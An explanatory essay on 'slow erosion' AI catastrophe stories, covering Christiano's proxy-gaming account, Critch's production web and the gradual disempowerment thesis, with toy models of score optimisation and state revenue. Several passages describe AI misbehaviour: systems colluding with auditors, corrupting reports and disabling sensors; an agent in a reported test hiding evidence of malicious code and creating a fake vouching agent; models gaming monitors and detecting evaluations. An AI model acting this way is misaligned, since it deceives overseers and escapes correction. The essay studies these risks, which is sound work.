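# AI catastrophe stories of slow erosion without a turning point

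## What a slow-erosion catastrophe story is

A slow-erosion story describes an AI catastrophe in which people lose influence over their own affairs through many small steps, with no single event deciding the outcome. In the better-known takeover story, AI systems seize control through a decisive and usually deliberate act.

The city has a finance office of twelve people. The office buys an AI system to forecast tax receipts because its forecasts are more accurate than the staff's. Two years later the system also drafts the split of money between departments, and the analysts check the draft. They find so few mistakes that the council does not replace analysts who retire. Then the council lets the system move money between departments during the year, up to a limit, which it later raises. The council sets the system the goal of reducing the number of complaints residents file about streets,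 parks and housing. Complaints fall, partly because potholes are repaired and partly because the complaint form is made longer, which reduces complaints about as well as the repairs do and costs much less.

In the fifteenth year, a newly elected majority wants to write the budget itself, but nobody on the staff has ever written one. The accounts have tens of thousands of lines that change every week, and the suppliers' contracts are based on those changes. A consultant estimates that returning to the old way would cost more than the city spends on its schools. The council debates the matter in public, follows the proper procedure, and votes to keep the system.

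Each time the system's role grew, people were delegating, which means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before. The complaint count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about. It stood for how well the city was kept, but it stopped being a reliable measure of that once the form was longer. The finance office underwent institutional drift, a gradual change in what an institution serves while its formal rules stay the same. It kept its name and its rules but came to serve the count more than the residents.

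The city's history has no turning point, meaning an event that settles the outcome and that people recognise as settling it. But it may well have a point of no return, the time after which a given group can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices. That point may have come when the last analyst who had built a budget by hand retired.

The closest parallel to this city in the literature is a workshop paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026). It describes institutions in which people still vote and allocate budgets, but very capable AI systems now make the real decisions. Lost skill is a major cause. Governments chase visible crises, and specialists in long-range problems leave or move to emergency duty. Once competence falls below some level, governments fund more urgent needs instead of rebuilding it. In Sahoo's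 simulation, human capacity falls past recovery in 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to contest AI decisions with a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems extends that to 25 to 35 years.

Those numbers come from a model rather than from data on real governments. The conclusion depends on the assumption that no rational institution would pay to maintain a capacity it seldom uses, which is the easiest step to doubt. Many institutions do pay for spare capacity, and Sahoo's own remedy, a constitutionally protected budget for prevention work, depends on governments being able to choose to do so.

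Even at its worst, the invented city can hire budget officers from the next city, or the national government can send some. The story becomes a catastrophe only when the same thing has happened in the next city, in the ministry, and in so many firms, courts and armies that nobody is left outside to help. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this distinction between a loss of control that can be reversed and one that can't. They point out that people delegate all the time and keep the means to change the rules or take the job back. Their pathway starts with a transfer of consequential authority, followed by a decline in people's ability to steer. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic means of restoring that ability remains, and each step needs its own evidence.

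Looser usage is common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes a risk of lost human agency that begins with people delegating key decisions to AI. The description also covers people who merely feel disempowered, which is a real but far smaller harm.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Most later definitions of existential risk derive from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied the term to threats that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" what it could become. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself rather than the risk of it. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future humanity can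 no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Slow erosion that ends in catastrophe without killing anyone belongs in the third group.

The argument for counting a loss of influence as a catastrophe, even if everybody lives, rests on the idea of a society's potential, which is roughly the range of good futures still open to it. To reach one of those futures, people have to be able to notice mistakes and change course. If they permanently lose that ability, the future depends on whatever is in control. It may go well for a long time, but if it stops going well, people cannot fix it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* repeats Ord's comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer on the day of the decision, but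 may already have lost much of the life they might have had.

Ord, however, reserves the term for cases in which very little of the potential survives, so a world where people merely have less say than before does not qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the label involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who thinks a future can be excellent without people in charge could accept every step of the city's story, even on a global scale, and still not call the result a catastrophe.

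Sienicki and Sienicki also give what amounts to a bookkeeping reason to keep slow erosion in view. Let E stand for any of three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment) and C for a civilisation-scale disaster that AI helps to bring about. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

An analyst who estimates how likely an AI disaster is, and how likely humanity would be to come through one, has estimated only the first term of the formula. The second term includes slow erosion without a disaster, and leaving it out assumes that it is zero. The formula follows from the rules of probability, but it doesn't help estimate how large the second term is.

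Some definitions of catastrophe seem to exclude slow erosion. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a passage in which Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Convergence Analysis answers that humanity's potential could disappear slowly, or without anyone noticing. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the damage. Such a point can be decisive even if nobody notices it. On this reading, a slow-erosion story can satisfy Ord's definition, since it may contain a point of no return even though it lacks a turning point.

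Whether an existential catastrophe must have a turning point depends on how it is defined. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). Expected value can fall through a series of losses, each too small to count as a catastrophe.

### "Whimper" and "bang"

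Writers on AI take their shorthand for the two kinds of ending from T. S. Eliot's 1925 poem "The Hollow Men", which closes with the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". The critic Edmund Wilson and others read the poem as a response to the First World War. Eliot told his brother in 1936 that it stood for the lowest point in his "sordid domestic affairs", according to *This is the way the world ends*, the T. S. Eliot Foundation's essay for the poem's centenary. Neither account concerns machines or institutions, and the AI debate has borrowed little from the poem beyond its tone.

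Bostrom brought the words "bang" and "whimper" into the study of existential risk in 2002, with a footnote to Eliot. He sorted disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, through accident or intent, and one of his examples was a badly programmed superintelligence. In a whimper, a technologically enhanced "posthuman" civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value are gone or almost gone.

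Bostrom's main example of a whimper is competition. Activities that people value, such as play, may give no competitive advantage, and those who spend resources on them lose ground to those who do not. Because machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, this selection could work far faster than biological evolution. If property rights held nearly perfectly, the people who kept up these activities, whom he called "hobbyists", would keep what they owned, though their share of the total would shrink. Without such rights, they might die out. He suspected that nobody could stop the process once it had started, so a whimper might be preventable only before it begins.

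The terms "bang" and "whimper" took on their present use for AI in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which used "going out with a whimper" for a slow loss of human control to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and "going out with a bang" for a sudden breakdown caused by influence-seeking systems. Christiano's whimper takes place in familiar institutions such as companies, police forces and legislatures, whereas Bostrom's requires a posthuman civilisation. Christiano's bang happens in a world that already depends on automation. It differs somewhat from the popular image of a malicious machine that catches its makers unawares, which he sets aside at the start as a stereotype.

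### How the two kinds of story differ

| Feature | Takeover story | Slow-erosion story |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One AI system, or several acting together | No single agent; firms, agencies, voters and many AI systems each contribute a little |
| Intention | The AI seeks control, usually as a means to some other goal | Nobody, human or machine, has to aim at the result |
| Date | A day or a short period in which control passes | Years or decades, with no day to single out |
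| Visible event | An escape, an attack, a coup | None; each change looks like ordinary purchasing or reform |
| Ending | Extinction or subjection, plain to any survivors | People may be alive and well off and still hold office, but cannot change course |

The rows describe typical cases, and actual stories mix them. A takeover story can begin with a long period in which a system hides its aims, and a slow-erosion story can include villains, such as a company that lobbies against every form of oversight. The classification depends on whether a single act settles the outcome. In the row on intention, seeking control does not imply malice. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources or continued operation could help a system with its task, whatever the task is. A slow-erosion story requires less intention. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people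 could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI.

A slow-erosion catastrophe has no single event to warn people that it is happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that small decreases in human control in armed forces might go undetected until people have already ceded their authority. It proposes looking for the trend in data collected over long periods, but concedes that researchers still need a formal definition of what they would be measuring.

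A slow-erosion story is hard to refute because it predicts rising incomes and orderly elections in its early decades, which we would also see if nothing were wrong. Its defenders therefore need to say what evidence would count against it, such as institutions handing work to AI and later taking it back without much trouble.

### The views and what divides them

Four positions on slow erosion recur. Christiano regards it as a likely form of failure, as do Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that institutions may stop serving people whose work they no longer need. Kasirzadeh expects accumulated damage to weaken society until a shock brings it down, so the erosion ends in a sudden break. Others doubt that erosion would continue to the end, either because a takeover would come first or because people would notice, resist and repair the damage. A fourth group questions whether the end state has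 to be bad, and holds that a handover, a deliberate transfer of ultimate decision-making power from people to AI, might be acceptable. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether institutions will keep serving people they don't need, whether AI progress is slow enough to allow decades of drift, and whether anyone could still reverse the process once its effects showed. The dispute over handover also depends on a question of value, whether a good future requires that people steer it. Two other questions are whether a writer can make an audience care about a disaster with no event in it, and why takeover stories have spread more widely.

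## Paul Christiano's account of optimising what can be measured

Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to give answers that rate well. In Part I of his March 2019 post *What failure looks like*, he imagines a society that has handed much of its work to systems that are very good at raising a score. Each score is a proxy for what people want, and the gap between the two matters more as the systems improve.

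### Why measurable goals win

In Christiano's first example, anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is different because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand what would make the choice a good one. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live well, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources.

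Institutions already lean towards the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning, in which software improves by adjusting itself to data or to a score, strengthens that tendency because it can search far more strategies than people can. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects such reasoning to weaken relative to strategies developed by trial and error, until the pursuit of easily measured goals determines where society goes. This assumes that AI helps much less with hard-to-measure goals than with easily measured ones. If AI advisers became as good at helping Bob think as at persuading him, the gap need not widen.

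People try to harness the new power by building proxies, and Christiano describes how four of them come apart:

- Corporations serve consumers as measured by profit. Eventually they make most of it by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in these corporations and try to use the proceeds to change something in the world. Their advisers end up manipulating them into believing that they have.
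- Police forces work to lower complaints and raise the public's sense of security. They come to do it by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators want laws that seem to solve real problems. In time the laws achieve this by weakening people's ability to perceive the problems at all.

Researchers had already seen harmless versions of this. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described in 2016 how a software agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Anyone watching the boat could see what had gone wrong, but a similar failure in an economy would be much harder to spot.

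### When does a better score make things worse?

An imperfect measure does not by itself lead to disaster. Suppose a police force chooses between policies using a score equal to each policy's true value plus an error. The value and error are independent random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a policy picked at random has an expected value of 0.

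The best-scoring of 10 policies has an expected score of about 2.2. Value and error vary equally, so on average half of any given score is value and half is luck:

E(value | score = s) = s/2.

The expected true value of the winner is therefore about 1.1. If the force searches 1,000 policies instead, the winner's expected score is 4.6 and its expected true value is 2.3. A force that cared only about true value should still prefer the longer list, because the true value has doubled, even though the gap between score and value has also doubled.

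For value to fall, the options must have some other property. One candidate is a heavy-tailed error, which means that huge errors are rare but far more common than under the bell curve. The top score in a long list then nearly always belongs to a policy with a huge error, which is unrelated to the policy's value. With errors from the Cauchy distribution, a textbook heavy-tailed curve, the winner's expected value is about 0.4 for 10 policies and less than 0.01 for 1,000. After the longer search, the force does about as well on average as if it had picked a policy at random.

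Choosing the policy with the highest score does harm only if some options raise the score by doing damage. In a version of the example with normal errors, one policy in 1,000 is a trick, such as intimidating people who complain, that adds 10 to the score and takes 5 from the value. A list of 10 policies contains a trick about 1% of the time, and a list of 1,000 about 63% of the time. When a list contains a trick, the trick almost certainly gets the highest score.

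| Assumption about the options | Expected value, best of 10 | Expected value, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) errors | 0.4 | under 0.01 |
| Normal errors, and one option in 1,000 is a harmful trick | 1.0 | −2.2 |

Christiano's corporations and police forces are cases of harmful tricks. His argument therefore needs, besides its statistical point, the empirical claim that such tricks exist for most of the measures that matter and that a strong enough search will favour them over honest improvement. This is plausible for complaint counts but less obvious for measles deaths, which are hard to reduce without preventing measles, as long as someone honest is counting.

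The calculation also assumes that nobody inspects the winning policy before adopting it. If an inspector recognised and rejected every trick, the expected value would return to 2.3.

### Why the repairs stop working

Christiano grants that for a while people notice the abuses, improve the proxies and ban the worst practices. But the economy keeps growing more complicated, and eventually working out a good fix is too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to trial and error too. A system that searches for better proxies must itself be judged by a proxy, possibly one with a longer horizon.

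In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the field it will work in quite well. But they are likely to automate the work of understanding a field and fitting AI to it. The people best placed to spot a trick would then no longer need to learn enough to spot it.

AI developers already face a small version of this problem. They use automated monitors to catch and penalise cheating during training, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheating that the monitors had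 missed. So a repair can work even when its monitor is imperfect, though nobody has shown that such methods would work on an economy.

In the last stage of Part I, large-scale reforms meet opposition from the systems they would change. If a company's systems maximise profit and a reform would cut profit, blocking the reform is another strategy that scores well. Millions of systems are running searches like this at once, and the opposition can arise without a conspiracy among them.

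Some readers took Part I to be about narrow or non-agentic AI, meaning software that does one job and doesn't pursue goals in the wider world. Christiano corrected this in an exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo. The correction matters because a tool that only forecasts tax receipts would not resist reform, but a system that plans months ahead to raise a number might, even if, unlike the systems in Part II, it doesn't seek influence for its own sake.

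### Why nobody may notice

Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people vaguely sense that something is wrong, and there may be strong populist movements for reform, but these are mostly badly aimed. Some states put on the brakes but quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Educated elites disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer for a time and it is fair to ask whether the purposes AI systems serve are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Looking prosperous is also one of the easily measured goals, so AI systems are optimising some of the evidence that would settle the argument.

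Christiano described the same future more personally in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. His default picture was that the world would "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less of what was going on. He compared humanity to someone very rich on paper who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever comes of them. This person can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

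Christiano gave Filan two reasons why people could not simply take the work back from AI systems. First, they would have no comparably efficient alternative, and giving up AI unilaterally would be costly, so they would have to act together. Second, by the time they were sure that things were going badly, the systems might control the machinery needed to replace them. He also said the drift would stay gradual largely because he did not expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought it could turn into violent conflict.

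### Two stories from 2021

The 2019 post gives few concrete details, but two stories from 2021 add some. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) follows the cycle of failure and repair over many rounds. "Outer" means that the systems pursue roughly what their training rewarded, and the fault is in the rewards.

The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons, and people who can no longer follow the details judge them by results. Early failures are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, so developers penalise advice that later turns out to be fraudulent. A factory colludes with its auditors to inflate its quarterly results, so developers train on the corrected figures. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt the messages coming out of it, so the army adds satellites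 and other checks. Each repair works, but it also makes the systems better at predicting what people will eventually find out.

In Christiano's story, people can still shut everything down for a while, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and AI forecasts show each government this. The systems people train to warn them of hidden dangers later fail too, because they can always produce something frightening and nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

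The seizure at the end looks like a takeover, but it isn't a turning point in the sense used here, because it doesn't settle the outcome and doesn't appear in any report people receive. Christiano says that by then experts find it unsurprising, and that it was not a sudden event they could have avoided had they known. The point of no return came earlier, and at different times for different groups. A single country had lost any tolerable way out while all countries together could still have stopped.

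One objection is that an inspection system could earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied to readers that developers would indeed train systems to explain dangers, so the plot would have to work by means people couldn't recognise as bad even if every catch were pointed out to them. He called this one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile for how hard alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) proves to be, how competent society is, and how badly things end. The story works much better as a test of whether good monitoring would be enough than as a forecast.

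Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focuses on competition rather than measurement. It describes a "production web" of automated companies, which begins when software firms sell assistants that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that refuse them fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Within a few years, they have replaced nearly all their staff, with generous retirement packages. The companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.

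The companies' boards can't tell whether they are serving people or appeasing them. Courts don't help either, because competition law judges harm largely by what happens to consumers, who are enjoying plenty of cheap goods. This legal test is itself a proxy, though Critch does not call it one. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to stop. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until people die out.

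Critch tells the story three times, always with the same ending. In one version managers automate first, in another engineers do, and in a third banks automate to keep pace while regulators demand more detailed reports. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front and even if somebody wanders off for a minute. Competitive pressure keeps the production web going. Aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough because others would take over its role, so Critch also wants measures that reduce the pressure itself.

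Competition may not be able to do all this by itself. Commenters on the post pointed out that a fully automated company whose systems served its shareholders could trade just as fast, and asked at what point it would start acting against their interests. If it never would, the production web also requires misaligned systems, which makes it much closer to Christiano's story. Critch could reply that shareholders' interests differ from everyone's, but that wouldn't explain why a company serving its shareholders would kill them.

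In Critch's production web story, which also has no turning point, everyone eventually recognises the disaster, but too late for this to help. In Christiano's 2019 account, people may never agree that anything has gone wrong.

### The warning of November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he thought the odds were something like a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible.

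Christiano used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them. This definition describes the outcome and leaves open how it comes about. The gradual erosion he called a "whimper" in 2019 would qualify if it ran its full course, but three years is very little time for such a slow process.

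According to Field, both speakers also warned in the lectures that training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping anyone, and that systems are learning to game the process. Field mostly paraphrases this, and the direct quotation on the point, that giving answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended, comes from Hinton. The worry is nevertheless close to the 2019 argument. Christiano's doubt about repairs also appears in the introduction to a podcast interview later that month, where Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised his view that better graders will help only for the next few generations of models.

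However, the scores in 2026 are mainly the grades that a few laboratories give their models in training, whereas in 2019 they were mainly profits, complaints and approval across a whole society. The misbehaviour is also more deliberate. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid the evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

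Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking. Reward hacking means taking actions that score well but that the designers did not intend. Reward seeking means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. The circling boat hacked its reward without any idea of what a reward was. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but holds back because it expects a grader to catch it, is seeking reward without hacking. Its behaviour looks fine, but it would cheat if it expected to get away with it. Part I could begin with hacking alone, whereas the 2021 story about sensors needs systems that seek reward. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in the lectures that systems can already notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

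Gibbs also reports a new version of Christiano's idea that nobody may notice what is happening. In the 2019 version, the uncertainty came mostly from complexity and from many systems each pursuing its own score. In 2026 Christiano described an AI system that deliberately creates confusion while a government tries to regain control, so that ordinary people can't tell whether AI, the government or a technology company is to blame.

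Much of the difference is in speed. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI could do most human work much faster, and about 50% within forty. In November 2026 he told Patel that, if nobody slowed down, the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year was perhaps one in three. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016.

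Christiano had allowed for such a change in the 2019 post. He wrote that the slow story assumed reasonably broad use of AI across society, and that the faster AI progressed, the closer his expectations would be to the familiar story of a sudden takeover. He thought the underlying problems would be much the same but would play out inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

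## The gradual disempowerment account, in which humans are no longer needed

In Christiano's account, AI systems do harm because they pursue a measure that no longer matches what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In their view, companies, governments and cultures treat people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview.

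Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and Duvenaud wrote the paper. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position*, a position paper, which is a format for defending a view.

### The six claims

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures shape people's lives, and at present they do a fair job of giving people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
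2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
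5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

In this account, "alignment" means the degree to which a system, such as a chatbot or an economy, gives people what they want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as votes, strikes and boycotts. Implicit alignment arises because the system needs people. A government may build schools because voters ask for them, which is explicit, and also because it needs people who can run power stations, which is implicit. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that we underrate implicit alignment because we have never seen a society without it.

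The argument depends mostly on claim 3. It doesn't need claim 4, which is close to Christiano's worry about proxies. Suppose a shipping company asks an honest and capable AI system how to cut costs. The system recommends ships without crews and accurately describes what this will do to the 900 sailors, and the directors go ahead. Nobody has gamed a measure and the system has done what its owners wanted, but the sailors have lost their wages, their union can no longer stop the ships, and the tax office has lost 900 taxpayers. If most industries do the same, people lose a great deal of influence without any AI system misbehaving.

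But if every AI system obeys its owner, the owners still seem to be in charge, and this becomes a story about a few very powerful people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI work will be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. This reply depends on some misalignment, because the owners lose power only if the systems that nobody can check stop serving them. The argument doesn't need the reply to show that most people, who live on wages and own little, would lose power.

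### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Earning and spending form a loop in which people earn money by making things for other people, and their spending determines what is worth making. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers, from farmers to baristas, earn a living by supplying it, and because somebody pays for the customer's work too.

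Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will take over the harder tasks too. Firms that keep people in every decision would fall behind firms that don't, and investors would favour the faster firms because an AI system can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for their workers, but they have almost no comparable obligations for software. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which young people don't train for jobs they expect to disappear and firms don't train them, so the supply of skilled people shrinks before AI has taken the jobs.

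The price of AI may slow the replacement of human workers. Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, not as soon as a demonstration shows it can do the work. People could therefore keep their work for years after AI is able to do it, then lose it quickly once AI costs less than their wages.

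In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do everything. A period of prosperity would therefore not show that the worry was mistaken.

In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence while staying well off. They live on stocks, government payments or a basic income as labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. If household spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, it would fall from 70% to 1.4% of total spending, and producers would have little reason to consider what households want. Most activity might then consist of AI systems building and supplying other AI systems.

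In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to meet their basic needs. This could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if the supply chains people depend on stopped being worth maintaining. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a long, pleasant period might come first, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles repeatedly, until some basic resource runs short. By then a family's acre of land could support an enormous number of digital minds, and letting the family keep it might seem decadent.

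Duvenaud argues that ownership, the obvious protection for people who are no longer needed, may fail. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned nearly everything became figureheads. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument against people collecting a small rent forever. The English aristocrats did not starve, and a small rent from a vast economy could provide a comfortable living.

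### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which ideas, habits and art forms compete to spread. Until now, these have needed human hosts. A recipe spreads because it feeds people. A harmful belief can spread too, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, those communities lose out to others and the belief dies out. This has never been a reliable safeguard, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but it has limited how harmful culture could become.

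AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works as well as transmit them. People have good reasons to let AI do this, because patience, affection and good tutoring are hard to get from other people, and a chatbot can supply something like them at any hour. Once much of a society's conversation passes through AI, people who avoid it also risk being left out.

The paper's example of an idea that thrives in machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The example is suggestive, but Sydney still depended on people to spread, largely because they found it fascinating.

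"Gradual Disempowerment" uses Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Modern tools have helped many of them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish inside a larger culture that people have little influence over. In the absolute version, AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, and an ideology hostile to people can survive without human believers. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because culture has no measure comparable to labour's share of income, which economists can track.

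### The state

States need taxpayers, soldiers, police, clerks and judges, and even a totalitarian ruler depends on guards who can refuse to shoot. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence has pushed governments to educate people and give them rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

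States are under pressure to replace soldiers and officials with AI partly because a country that keeps humans in these roles may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI administrators would also be cheaper and, if they stayed under control, would not take bribes or build factions, which appeals most to governments that fear their own officials.

A state in relative disempowerment might be pleasant to live in, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and few people understand the result. Police can predict protests and stop them before they begin. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats human involvement in its decisions as a security risk and removes it. Citizens are then subject to laws they can't understand without a machine's help.

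Duvenaud described to Wiblin how repression might begin even in a democracy. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and could use AI systems to help them organise, they could protest all day, and governments might decide that they can't tolerate this. Governments would also no longer have to let people move about freely so that they can get to work.

### A government that stops living on wages

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from taxes on people's work. Workers demand better pensions, which would cost 2 units a year. If the government refuses, a tenth of the country's work stops for the year and revenue falls by 6 units. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for the better pensions.

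Thirty years later, AI-run companies pay most of the taxes, and taxes on wages bring in 5 units. The same strike now costs the government half a unit, so it saves money by refusing. Its reasons to educate people change too. Suppose extra schooling costs 1 unit a year and raises wages and the taxes on them by 3%.

| | Work brings in 60% of revenue | Work brings in 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of granting the pensions | 2 | 2 |
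| Cost of a strike by a tenth of the workforce | 6 | 0.5 |
| Extra tax from the schooling, less its cost | +0.8 | −0.85 |

The table is based on a budget that has stayed the same size. If the budget has grown tenfold to 1,000 units, work brings in 50, and schooling pays for itself again, returning 1.5 for each unit spent. The strikers are no better off, because their strike costs the government only 5, while the pensions, at 2% of revenue, now cost 20. A rich state might therefore keep paying for good schools while ignoring every demand for a larger share.

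The table also leaves out votes. An elected government that refuses popular pensions can lose office wherever its money comes from, so losing revenue from citizens would not make it ignore them unless elections also weakened. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because a government that no longer needs people's cooperation has less to lose by restricting their rights. Whether it would dare to try depends partly on its army, since human soldiers may refuse to act against strikers who include their relatives.

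### Do oil states bear this out?

Some governments already get their revenue from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil sold abroad. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a precedent. When a state doesn't tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and the state can spend its income on keeping the elite and the army loyal.

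Equatorial Guinea fits this description. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but much of the population stayed poor. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it has a strong democracy and generous public services. Its government still relies heavily on taxing people who work, because it puts its oil income into a fund and spends only about the fund's expected return each year. Norway was also a democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil in 1969, whereas Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when its oil began to flow. The institutions each country already had may have affected it more than oil did.

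Qatar is harder for the theory to explain. Its citizens, a small minority of the population, pay no income tax, get free schooling and health care, and often have government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work and have far fewer rights. If being needed protected people, one would expect the foreign workers to be treated better than the citizens.

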